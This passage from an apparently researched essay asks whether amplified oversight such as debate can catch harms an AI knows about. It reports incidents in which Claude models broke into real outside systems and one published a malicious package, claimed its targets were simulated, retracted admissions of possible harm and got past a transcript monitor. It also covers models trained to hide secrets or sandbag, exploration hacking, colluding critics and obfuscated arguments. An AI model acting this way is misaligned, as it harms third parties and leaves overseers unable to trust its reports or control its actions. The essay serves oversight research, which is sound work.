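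A later paper, *HARC* (2026), also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions and trains models to connect them. However, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can differ between categories of risk, so a probe trained on familiar harms might miss a new kind. The harm in their experiments is also usually obvious from the request. Recognizing that someone is asking for help with a crime is much easier than foreseeing that a proposed set of switch positions will burn out a power line.

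A model can recognize a harm and still choose it. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) showed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model many pairs of harms and asked which was worse in each. A single severity scale agreed with 98% of its preferences and roughly matched the real stakes. They had the model rank goals in the same way, then made it choose between doing a harm and losing a goal. Together, the two rankings explained over half of the variation in its choices on new combinations. The model was less likely to do harm when the harm was more severe, and more likely when the goal was more important.

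Both measurements are behavioral. They suggest that when this model chose a severe harm, it usually had the information that the harm was severe, so the choice was not a mistake in DeepMind's sense. But the prompts mostly stated the harm outright, so the experiment barely tested whether the model could have foreseen it. In the more realistic versions, where the model worked through a simulated mailbox, it took harmful actions less often, largely because it never reached the decision. A low rate of harm in those versions was therefore weak evidence that the model would refuse.

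### Models that keep secrets

Unlike the researchers in the experiments described so far, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, deliberately taught models to withhold a particular fact so that they could compare ways of getting it out. One model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. A third had learned the user's gender and adjusted its advice accordingly, while denying that it knew. Each model clearly used its secret. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, tried to guess each one.

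The most successful methods didn't require access to the model's activations. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In another, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy might not apply. With these methods, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, though it had five guesses at the instruction and only two genders to choose from.

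| Method, when the auditor asked directly | Encoded instruction and user's gender | Secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of a reply, or having the model speak as the user | Over 90% success | Much less effective |
| Reading likely words or features from the activations | Some improvement, but less than above | Largely ineffective |
| Adding noise to activations, or sampling more randomly | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |

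The secret word was hard to recover partly because training had suppressed it in English. Combining the other prompts with requests for the word in another language noticeably improved the results. An earlier study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), found that while a model was giving hints, the unspoken word "smile" appeared among the likely next words in its later layers. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a method that uses only activations recovered secrets from models of this kind about as well as a tool trained to describe activations in words.

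Cywiński and colleagues suggest that internal methods did worse when the auditor asked directly because a model can refuse to name its secret word without retrieving it. The activations may then contain no sign of the word. When the same model gives hints, it has to use the word, and internal methods do better. This complicates the internal criterion, because the word is stored in the model's weights in both cases, but a probe reads only the activations on one input. Someone who reads a model's activations only while it answers a safety question could miss a fact that it uses when it plans.

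The way researchers train a secret into a model can make their methods for finding it look better than they are. In an early draft, the internal methods worked unrealistically well because training on a small set of examples had left traces of the secret throughout the activations. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. They warn that a secret acquired over a long and varied training process might be harder to find. They add that an auditor allowed a longer conversation might not have needed special methods at all.

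Cywiński and colleagues did not try fine-tuning their models to reveal the secret, so the evidence on that method comes from models that hide an ability. Researchers usually create these by password-locking, as Hofstätter and colleagues did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses the same technique to make one model that underperforms broadly and another that underperforms narrowly. Entering the password proves that the model has the ability, and investigators lack such proof for an ordinary model.

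Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to fully restore the hidden ability. Hofstätter and colleagues made a lock that was harder to remove. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden ability, but steering (pushing the activations in a chosen direction) did not. On writing code, only fine-tuning worked on these models. These results favor a generous behavioral criterion, because methods high on its ladder recovered abilities that internal methods missed. For a new danger, however, good demonstrations may be as hard to get as labels.

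### Did the Claude models know that their targets were real?

Investigators of a real accident have no password and no planted answer. Anthropic used questions, edited replays and activation readings to reassess the 2026 incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The hardest case was Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that the internet was simulated while it worked to publish a malicious package.

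Researchers paused copies of the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to the plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By its 250th action this had fallen to about 15%, and when it published the package, over a thousand actions later, it was close to zero. The evidence that its targets were real had grown over the same period, so a lack of information does not seem to explain the change.

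The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that its operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% for an ordinary question). When it admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and said that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. Anthropic points out that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of what the model believed.

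These results make a fairly good case that Mythos 5 knew, if the behavioral criterion allows a question early in the run. The fresh copies that judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems strengthen that case. But the copies saw each piece of evidence separately, so their judgments show what the model could recognize, which may be more than it had concluded in the middle of a long task. The definition also requires copies to recognize a simulation when they see one, and the 79% figure does not establish that they can. If the criterion allowed only a plain question at the moment of publication, the model would not count as having known.

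The replays tested whether the model continued only because it believed it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted it just before it committed to the plan and added signs that the target was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. When a line of output explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

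This last result could mean that the model had only suspected its target was real, since one might expect the extra line to change nothing if it had already known. Or the model may have already known, and the line simply removed its excuse. A further test shows why it is risky to infer ignorance from the model's actions. When researchers reminded it to attack only the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since the reminder. The instruction was still in its context, but the steps it had taken since then had weakened the effect.

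The internal evidence is more limited. One tool measured how closely activations resembled the activations that normally precede a given word. Signs of words such as "probably" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable text. Another tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, described the environment as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model had explicitly written that it was simulated. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats both results as weak. The researchers edited the transcripts rather than the activations, so they did not test whether an internal representation of "real" affected the model's behavior.

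The stronger internal criterion requires that a system use the information it represents, and Mythos 5 has not been shown to meet it. A negative result would also be hard to interpret. In five places, the model reasoned that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. If that was its general attitude, a representation of the truth might have had little influence on its choices, and editing that representation would have changed little. The criterion is therefore hard to apply to a system that has the information but is indifferent to it.

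Claude Opus 4.7 is a simpler case, at least on whether it knew its target was real. When researchers asked whether the target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said in 75% of its answers that it was authorized, but when they asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it was not authorized. If answers to such follow-up questions count, it could be said to have known that it lacked permission as well. But the question was leading, and the researchers would need to put it to a model that had permission before relying on the answer. In replays, a notice forbidding access cut the share of runs that touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, so the model's belief about permission probably guided its actions.

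An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a sealed replica. It had counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy counted 66%. Later it recognized a real company's name and stopped its attack, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it stopped every time. The model seems more likely to have reached a false conclusion through biased reasoning than to have hidden a true one, though Anthropic also found weak internal signs that it was rationalizing.

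Anthropic also tested an AI monitor that reads transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

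## If knowing means being able to report, could amplified oversight suffice?

Anthropic's monitor largely failed because it relied on Claude Mythos 5's own account of its actions. With amplified oversight, developers try to avoid this weakness by giving a second AI a reason to dispute the first one's account.

Shah and colleagues' goal is for a person to be able to judge each output as well as if they understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. Understanding the AI's reasons is informed oversight applied to a single output. Reflection matters too, because someone can know every relevant fact and still decide badly out of haste or bias.

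Reaching this goal would still leave gaps. Amplified oversight addresses misalignment caused by a flawed training signal, but a system that received good feedback throughout training can still pursue an unwanted goal in unfamiliar situations. Shah and colleagues also expect full oversight to take too many resources to apply to every action of a very powerful system, so less resource-intensive AI monitors would have to check most of them. The question here is only whether amplified oversight could suffice for the outputs it examines.

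### How debate works

DeepMind's researchers plan to focus on debate, which extends simpler kinds of feedback. When people cannot demonstrate a task, they can still rate an AI's attempts. When rating becomes too hard, a second AI can help by writing a critique. When people cannot tell whether the critique is right, an AI can critique that too.

Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which would take even expert lawyers a very long time to check. Suppose a city asks an AI for a contract to supply its hospitals with electricity, and the AI plants a flaw. A definition near the beginning classes hospitals as "flexible customers", and a clause two thousand pages later lets the supplier disconnect flexible customers without notice. A second copy of the AI searches for flaws and quotes both passages to a human judge. The first copy replies that another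 clause guarantees hospitals a constant supply. The second copy points out that the guarantee ends after a year. The judge rejects the contract after reading a few lines instead of thousands of pages.

The judge's decision also determines the training reward, which goes to the first copy if the judge accepts the contract and to the second if the judge rejects it. If critics usually find planted flaws, the first copy should learn not to plant them. Shah and colleagues say this works only if it is harder for a debater to avoid getting caught in a lie than for its opponent to refute the lie.

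### The argument from reportability

The behavioral criterion seems to suit this method well, because it counts as knowledge only what an AI could be brought to report, and debate rewards AI systems for reporting. The argument that amplified oversight could suffice has four premises:

1. The harm that overseers need to rule out is harm the system knows about.
2. The system knows about a harm only if some allowed elicitation procedure would get it to report the harm.
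3. Amplified oversight carries out those procedures, or makes reporting the harm the winning move.
4. The judge can tell a true report from a false one.

If all four are true, no known harm gets past the overseer.

The first premise excludes mistakes, as DeepMind's plan does, but the second excludes much more because it counts an AI as knowing only what it can report. Shah and colleagues want amplified oversight to take account of reasons that an AI cannot put into words, such as statistical patterns learned from a large dataset. By the behavioral criterion, the protein designer that could not report clumping did not know about it, so the argument could succeed without protecting any patients. Accepting the second premise therefore means adopting a smaller goal than DeepMind's.

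### An overseer who asks nothing

The second premise also doesn't specify which procedures are allowed. If a developer allows exactly the procedures that its own oversight uses, the third premise is true by definition, because the system then counts as not knowing about any harm that oversight fails to bring out.

The same reasoning would vindicate an overseer who asks nothing. If no procedures are allowed, the AI counts as knowing nothing, so oversight cannot miss a harm the AI knows about. In the earlier example of 40 harmful plans, this overseer could approve all 40 and truthfully say that oversight had stopped every harm the AI knew about.

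The argument is relevant to safety only if the set of procedures does not depend on the oversight in use. A developer might allow everything that a well-equipped laboratory could do within a stated budget, including fine-tuning. The third premise is then the factual claim that debate gets as much out of an AI as the best of these procedures would. That claim could easily be false. In the experiments with password-locked models, fine-tuning recovered some hidden coding ability that prompting did not. A critic with such a hidden ability might never use it in a debate.

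A developer can choose either set, but cannot use the narrow one to defend the third premise and the broad one to reassure the public, because that would switch between two meanings of "could", as David Lewis warned.

### Playing to win

With the broad set, the third premise depends on incentives. A debater is rewarded for winning, whether or not its report is true. Suppose a debater criticizing a harmful plan knows of a real but technical flaw that would convince the judge 60% of the time, and can also invent a simple flaw that would convince the judge 80% of the time. It has a better chance of winning with the invented flaw. The judge may still reject the harmful plan, but would never learn what was wrong with it and would reject a harmless plan on the same grounds.

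Training can also fail to elicit the true report. Reinforcement learning rewards only what a model tries, so if the vault AI that needed a password never reports the tampering in a practice debate, training cannot reward the report. A misaligned model might avoid certain moves on purpose so that training does not reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking.

Two copies of a misaligned model might also let each other's flaws pass. Shah and colleagues discuss a similar risk with AI judges. They argue that a judge has to overlook a bad behavior reliably to protect it, because flagging it even half the time is probably enough to train it away. The same argument seems to apply to critics.

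The best evidence on how these incentives work comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which an AI supplies the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a judge that never saw the correct answers. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic that argued against the solution, and the critic's reward rose as the solver's fell.

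Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

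Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. Accuracy also rose when the researchers had prompted the model to be misaligned, so the incentives can overcome a bad instruction. A goal learned in training might be harder to override.

These results depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also acknowledge that a word limit can keep a critic from explaining a complicated objection, which is a real drawback if the objection is a true report of harm.

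In a similar experiment by Wells and others, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, since both the solver and the judge had little left to learn. Neither experiment measured whether critics reported everything they could have been made to report. To test that, researchers could give a critic a secret fact about a flaw, as Cywiński and colleagues gave their models secrets, and compare what the critic reveals in a debate with what other methods extract.

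### Flaws that neither side can find

Even an honest critic may be unable to convince a judge who reasons well. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime, although it equals 89 × 97. Any number that is not prime has a divisor between 2 and its square root, so the debater splits the numbers from 2 to 92 into seven equal ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Only the claim about 80 to 92 is false, and the opponent can refute it by naming 89.

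If the number has hundreds of digits, no publicly known method can find the divisor in a reasonable time. A fast test can still show that a divisor exists, so both debaters know that one of the claims is false. But the opponent can only guess which range to challenge. The first debater then splits that range again, and the debate will almost certainly end on a true claim.

In this example the judge could run the fast test too, but a debate about a plan's safety may have no such test. Without one, the judge couldn't tell whether an opponent who insists that an argument contains a flaw somewhere is right or is lying about a sound argument. Rejecting every argument that draws this complaint would therefore let a dishonest opponent defeat sound ones.

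This is a bigger problem for the argument from reportability than ignorance would be. Both debaters would say that the number is not prime if they were rewarded for true answers. Similarly, an AI might be able to report that a plan is dangerous but be unable to show where the danger lies. It would know about the harm by the behavioral criterion, and it might report the harm in the debate, but the judge would have no reason to believe the report, so the fourth premise would fail.

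Shah and colleagues describe a remedy for a different trick, in which a debater asserts a claim in one line of argument and denies it in another. The opponent may erase the debater's memory of the debate, ask about the claim directly, and hold the debater to the answer. This discourages inconsistency, but it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the debater in the prime number example can give the same false answer every time.

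### What the proofs guarantee

Theorists have tried to design debate rules under which the honest side wins anyway. In the original 2018 proposal for debate, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with little time could settle extremely hard problems by following one path through a vast tree of possible arguments. But the proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power and so could always find the hidden divisor.

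*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, drops that assumption. An honest debater with realistic computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large computer program, they explain, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. The judge may need to check only one step, but the debaters' work can grow as large as the full tree of arguments. The method therefore covers a smaller class of problems.

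*Prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 proposal, still follows a short path through the argument. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and is rewarded if it correctly says which. The debate moves to that subclaim and continues this way until a person can check the answer directly.

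In the example with seven ranges, the estimator can treat exactly one of the seven claims as false and give each the same chance of being the false one. It then assigns a probability of zero to the overall claim and 6/7 to each separate claim. A prover that does not know where the divisor is cannot expect to gain by disputing these probabilities. If it bets that a particular claim is true, it gains 1/7 with probability 6/7 and loses 6/7 with probability 1/7, for an average of zero.

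Among other things, the proof requires an honest prover to be able to answer every question its argument could lead to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that such an AI "in some sense" knows the answer. Their definition is a strict form of the behavioral criterion, because a single strategy from a fixed set has to answer the main question and all the subquestions correctly. The definition does not depend on who wins the debate, so it avoids the triviality objection. But it excludes an AI that can tell a plan is dangerous without being able to answer the subquestions.

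Second, the argument must be *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find a drug effective, and the conclusion follows the majority. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies support the drug, a single error overturns the conclusion and ρ is 50. The estimator can defeat a correct argument if it is unstable, so the method would reject some safe plans to avoid approving harmful ones.

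Let d be the number of levels in the argument. An honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against any prover, some estimator with moderately more computing power can hold the average payoff to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where the estimator can make η smaller by computing more. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one. If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is now the error that the developer is willing to tolerate.

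With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 1%, the method guarantees that over 95% of answers are correct, but only if the prover's knowledge and the argument's stability each fail on no more than about 39 questions in a million. The guarantee also applies only to the average. If 40 plans in 1,000 are harmful, an AI that calls every plan harmless is right 96% of the time, so the guarantee could hold even if the AI approved all 40.

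The theorem's first version also defined stability in a way that left an error in the main proof. The July 2026 revision corrects this error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average-case guarantee with one that holds for every individual question. The first AI breaks its claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. The second AI computes how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, the first AI loses. Otherwise the second AI picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues there. If the original claim is false, each level has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another false claim, so the chance of exposing the lie over d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. Following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

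With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 290 repetitions raise that chance to 99%. If the argument splits into 99 parts at each level, checking every final subclaim would take 970,299 checks.

The second AI in this method doesn't report any knowledge of the flaw. It only needs to understand the structure of the argument, and the first AI's own commitments expose the lie. Amplified oversight might therefore catch some harms that neither AI could have pointed out, which would be more than the argument from reportability implies.

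However, Li and colleagues prove a limit. Any method that learns about human judgment only by asking people questions needs on the order of ρ^d questions. Claims about safety may often have a high ρ. "This plan is harmless" might mean that each of its 1,000 steps is harmless, in which case one bad step makes the claim false and ρ is 1,000. If the critic can recognize the bad step, it can point to that step, as in the hospital contract. Otherwise, the proof offers little improvement over checking all the steps. Engineers could lower ρ by adding redundancy, so that the plan stays safe when a few steps go wrong.

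### A safety case and its conditions

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues worked out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

They say that debate would also need good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that the debaters explore their options properly in training. With all of these, they argue, developers would have a training signal that rewards the behavior they want. These conditions correspond closely to the weak points of the argument from reportability. Exploration bears on the third premise, and human input and obfuscated arguments bear on the fourth.

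Even then, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* limits its conclusion to low-stakes settings, where a small number of errors is acceptable and developers can keep training the system while it works. It considers an AI that does safety research inside a company and is not extremely superhuman. This restriction fits a guarantee about averages. The safety case would not cover an AI that could cause a disaster with one bad plan, unless researchers extended it to higher stakes, which the team hopes to do.

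### Can judges recognize a true report?

The proofs treat people's answers to the final small questions as the standard of truth. Experiments are needed to test whether real judges deserve that trust, and studies up to 2024 had mixed results. Debate often helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but Shah and colleagues note that when everyone had the same information, it did little better than asking the judge directly.

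Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved programming or logic problems and defended its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They then added a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. They scored the judge on how well it identified both right and wrong answers, and reviewed samples of its correct verdicts to see whether it had checked the problem for itself.

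| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (logic) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

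The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two differences could be due to chance. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. Judges in these pairs accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, which is the improvement an overseer would want most. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize what it had read instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

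Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, the judge's verdicts in the three successful pairs stayed the same 94% to 99% of the time. This helps anyone who wants a method that uses little compute, but it also means the experiment provides little evidence about long debates that narrow a dispute step by step, which the proofs need for problems too large to judge at once. Elasky and colleagues also cite Engels and others' comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best but every method worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

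People may benefit from debate even where AI judges do not. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people about unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the people started with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. It did not improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements.

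Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Most of the other AI judges did not improve nearly as much as people did.

The improvement among people is encouraging, but guessing between two statements would be right 50% of the time, so a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is far from meeting the fourth premise. A critic trained against such a judge would have many errors to exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative rhetoric moved the verdicts of 369 participants by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

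Groups of judges may do better. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of their methods for combining verdicts significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with larger panels.

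## If knowing means representing internally, could amplified oversight suffice?

In DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues count everything in the system as part of what it knows, including reasons it cannot put into words. But amplified oversight, as they describe it, uses the AI itself to make its reasons legible, and most of their methods rely on AI systems that write explanations or arguments. They want amplified oversight to also take into account reasons the AI cannot put into words, but they don't say how.

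The behavioral criterion removes the tension, because a reason that no allowed procedure would bring out does not count as known. The internal criterion brings it back. The argument that amplified oversight could suffice then has these premises:

1. The harm that overseers need to rule out is harm the system knows about.
2. The system knows about a harm if its computation represents the harm and uses that representation.
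3. With AI help, overseers can learn everything that the system represents and uses in this way.
4. Overseers who have learned it judge the output correctly.

The second premise doesn't mention reports, so the argument depends mostly on the third. A debate could bring out everything an AI is able to say and still miss a danger that the AI represents internally. The best-known case against the third premise comes from the Alignment Research Center's report on the SmartVault.

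### Better labels from a human operator

A human simulator answers as a person watching the footage would, so it misleads the owner only when that person would be wrong. If the people labeling the training cases understood as much as the predictor does, a reporter that imitated them would give the same answers as a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider several ways to make the labelers better informed and look for a bad reporter that would still do well in training.

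"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. The operator labels the camera as tampered with, so training penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer and rewards a direct translator.

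A more thorough simulator would still pass. It reasons with human ideas, but it checks all 100 weaknesses and so discovers that the operator used number 9. It gives a wrong answer only when the predictor has missed the operator's trick, and in that case a direct translator is wrong too. The two reporters start to give different answers later, when the vault's AI uses an idea that no person has. The report's example is an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors, under conditions that look harmless to people, so the thorough simulator would find nothing wrong.

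Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. In their model, an evaluator, which could be a person, a team or some other mechanism, scores an AI's answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, then any AI that earns the best possible score in every situation must be simulating the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, training may still produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation.

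For example, an AI might learn to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. The labels fit two rules equally well, "say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say." These rules differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. Giving the engineer AI assistants would leave fewer such cases, but the theorem applies as long as any remain. It shows what training may produce, but not how often. It also assumes that the training method has no preference among AIs that perform equally well, so it might not apply to a method that favored some of them for how they work internally.

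### The cost of explaining what an AI has learned

The next proposal is to use amplified oversight, in which AI assistants improve people's understanding. The assistants could come from debate, from *iterated amplification*, which builds answers to hard questions out of answers to easier ones, or from *recursive reward modeling*, in which people train AI helpers on simple tasks and use them to judge harder ones. The assistants would suggest hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, which Christiano and colleagues loosely call "doing science". An operator who had learned the fact about transistors could use it in a training case and label it correctly. The thorough simulator, which has only the old human ideas, would then fail.

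Christiano and colleagues give these methods their best case by assuming that the assistants are safe and describe what they find as honestly as they can, which sets aside problems such as obfuscated arguments. Christiano had already looked for obstacles to debate and amplification, and thought the most severe were those that remain even under this assumption.

They object that explanation may take too much computing. The predictor learned by *gradient descent*, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce its error. These adjustments need not correspond to arguments or experiments that a person could follow. There is no obvious reason why explanation and gradient descent should need the same amount of computing to acquire the same knowledge. Explanation could need less for some facts, but gradient descent could need much less for others. An assistant able to teach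 those other facts might then take far more computing to train than the predictor that uses them.

Suppose that training the vault's predictor takes 100 days of computing, and that teaching people everything it has learned would take 500 more, but its developers will accept only 10. A reporter could then pass every test by reasoning as well as possible with whatever people and their assistants had come to understand in those 10 days. It would fail to report an attack that relied on anything else the predictor had learned.

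Giving people the AI's data would not necessarily help. Sometimes a better instrument is enough, as in 1846, when Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope after astronomers had worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that streams its laser measurements to its owner, who has the same data as the drone's AI but can't read the shapes of objects from it.

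The objection that explanation would take too much effort is plausible, but nobody has established it. Christiano and colleagues support it with an intuition about models that predict how proteins fold, not with measurements. They allow that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Their worst-case standard requires only a coherent story of failure, but a developer who wants to know whether debate will work on a particular system would need an estimate of how much effort explanation takes.

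### Adopting the AI's model of the world

If gradient descent learns so efficiently, people could try to use its results directly. In *imitative generalization*, a computer searches for a change to people's picture of the world, which might be a very long set of notes on how memory chips behave. A model learns to predict the forecasts people would make, with AI help, if they accepted a given set of notes. The computer then searches for the notes that lead to the best forecasts, penalizing notes that people find improbable. Debate could do something similar if the debaters proposed whole models of the world and people tested them against the data, though a single move might then be about as large as the debater itself.

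This would solve the computing problem if the search found as much knowledge as the predictor's training did, with the same amount of computing. People would have that knowledge when they wrote the labels, and a reporter limited to what assistants could explain would fail. Christiano and colleagues consider the method even more speculative than debate, but they again assume it works.

They hope that the best notes would add facts about transistors and leave ideas such as "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the model that forecasts best doesn't use those ideas. It might also use the word "diamond" for something else, which would be more dangerous if nobody noticed. People could then use the model to forecast every frame of the video, but not to find out whether the diamond is in the room. They could label only what the camera will show, so a human simulator would pass the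 training again.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the underlying rules, but with the running code, people might need only a few years to work out which parts correspond to chairs and people. The right match might be obvious once someone found it, but the researchers want a way to recognize it for every model, and they don't have one. They conclude that better labels are not enough and that training must also favor the direct translator on some other basis.

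Shah and colleagues cite this conclusion. They still plan to focus on debate, because they are more hopeful about improving the training signal than about controlling what a model learns from a flawed signal.

### When the AI lacks human concepts

Christiano and colleagues call this problem *ontology mismatch*, where an *ontology* is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. The standard example is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects. They consider such a clean difference unlikely. They also think it would be easier to deal with than most, because science is good at working out how small things make up large ones. An AI might also predict how a society will behave from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about models whose concepts differ from ours without being more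 detailed or more general. In 2021, they could recognize some of the structure inside language models but could make little sense of the rest, and they did not know whether more capable models would be easier or harder to understand.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) made an early proposal for translating between ontologies, using a function φ that maps each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one. The function should let either model simulate the other and make their predictions about sensory data as similar as possible. If U scores outcomes in the old model, U combined with φ can score outcomes in the new one. Christiano and colleagues object that this could fail if someone tampers with the sensors so that a robbed vault looks like a safe one. The function that best preserves people's predictions then matches the robbed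 vault to a safe vault.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when a translation is guaranteed to exist. Suppose that a person and an AI make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. The person's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
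- *Redundancy*: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

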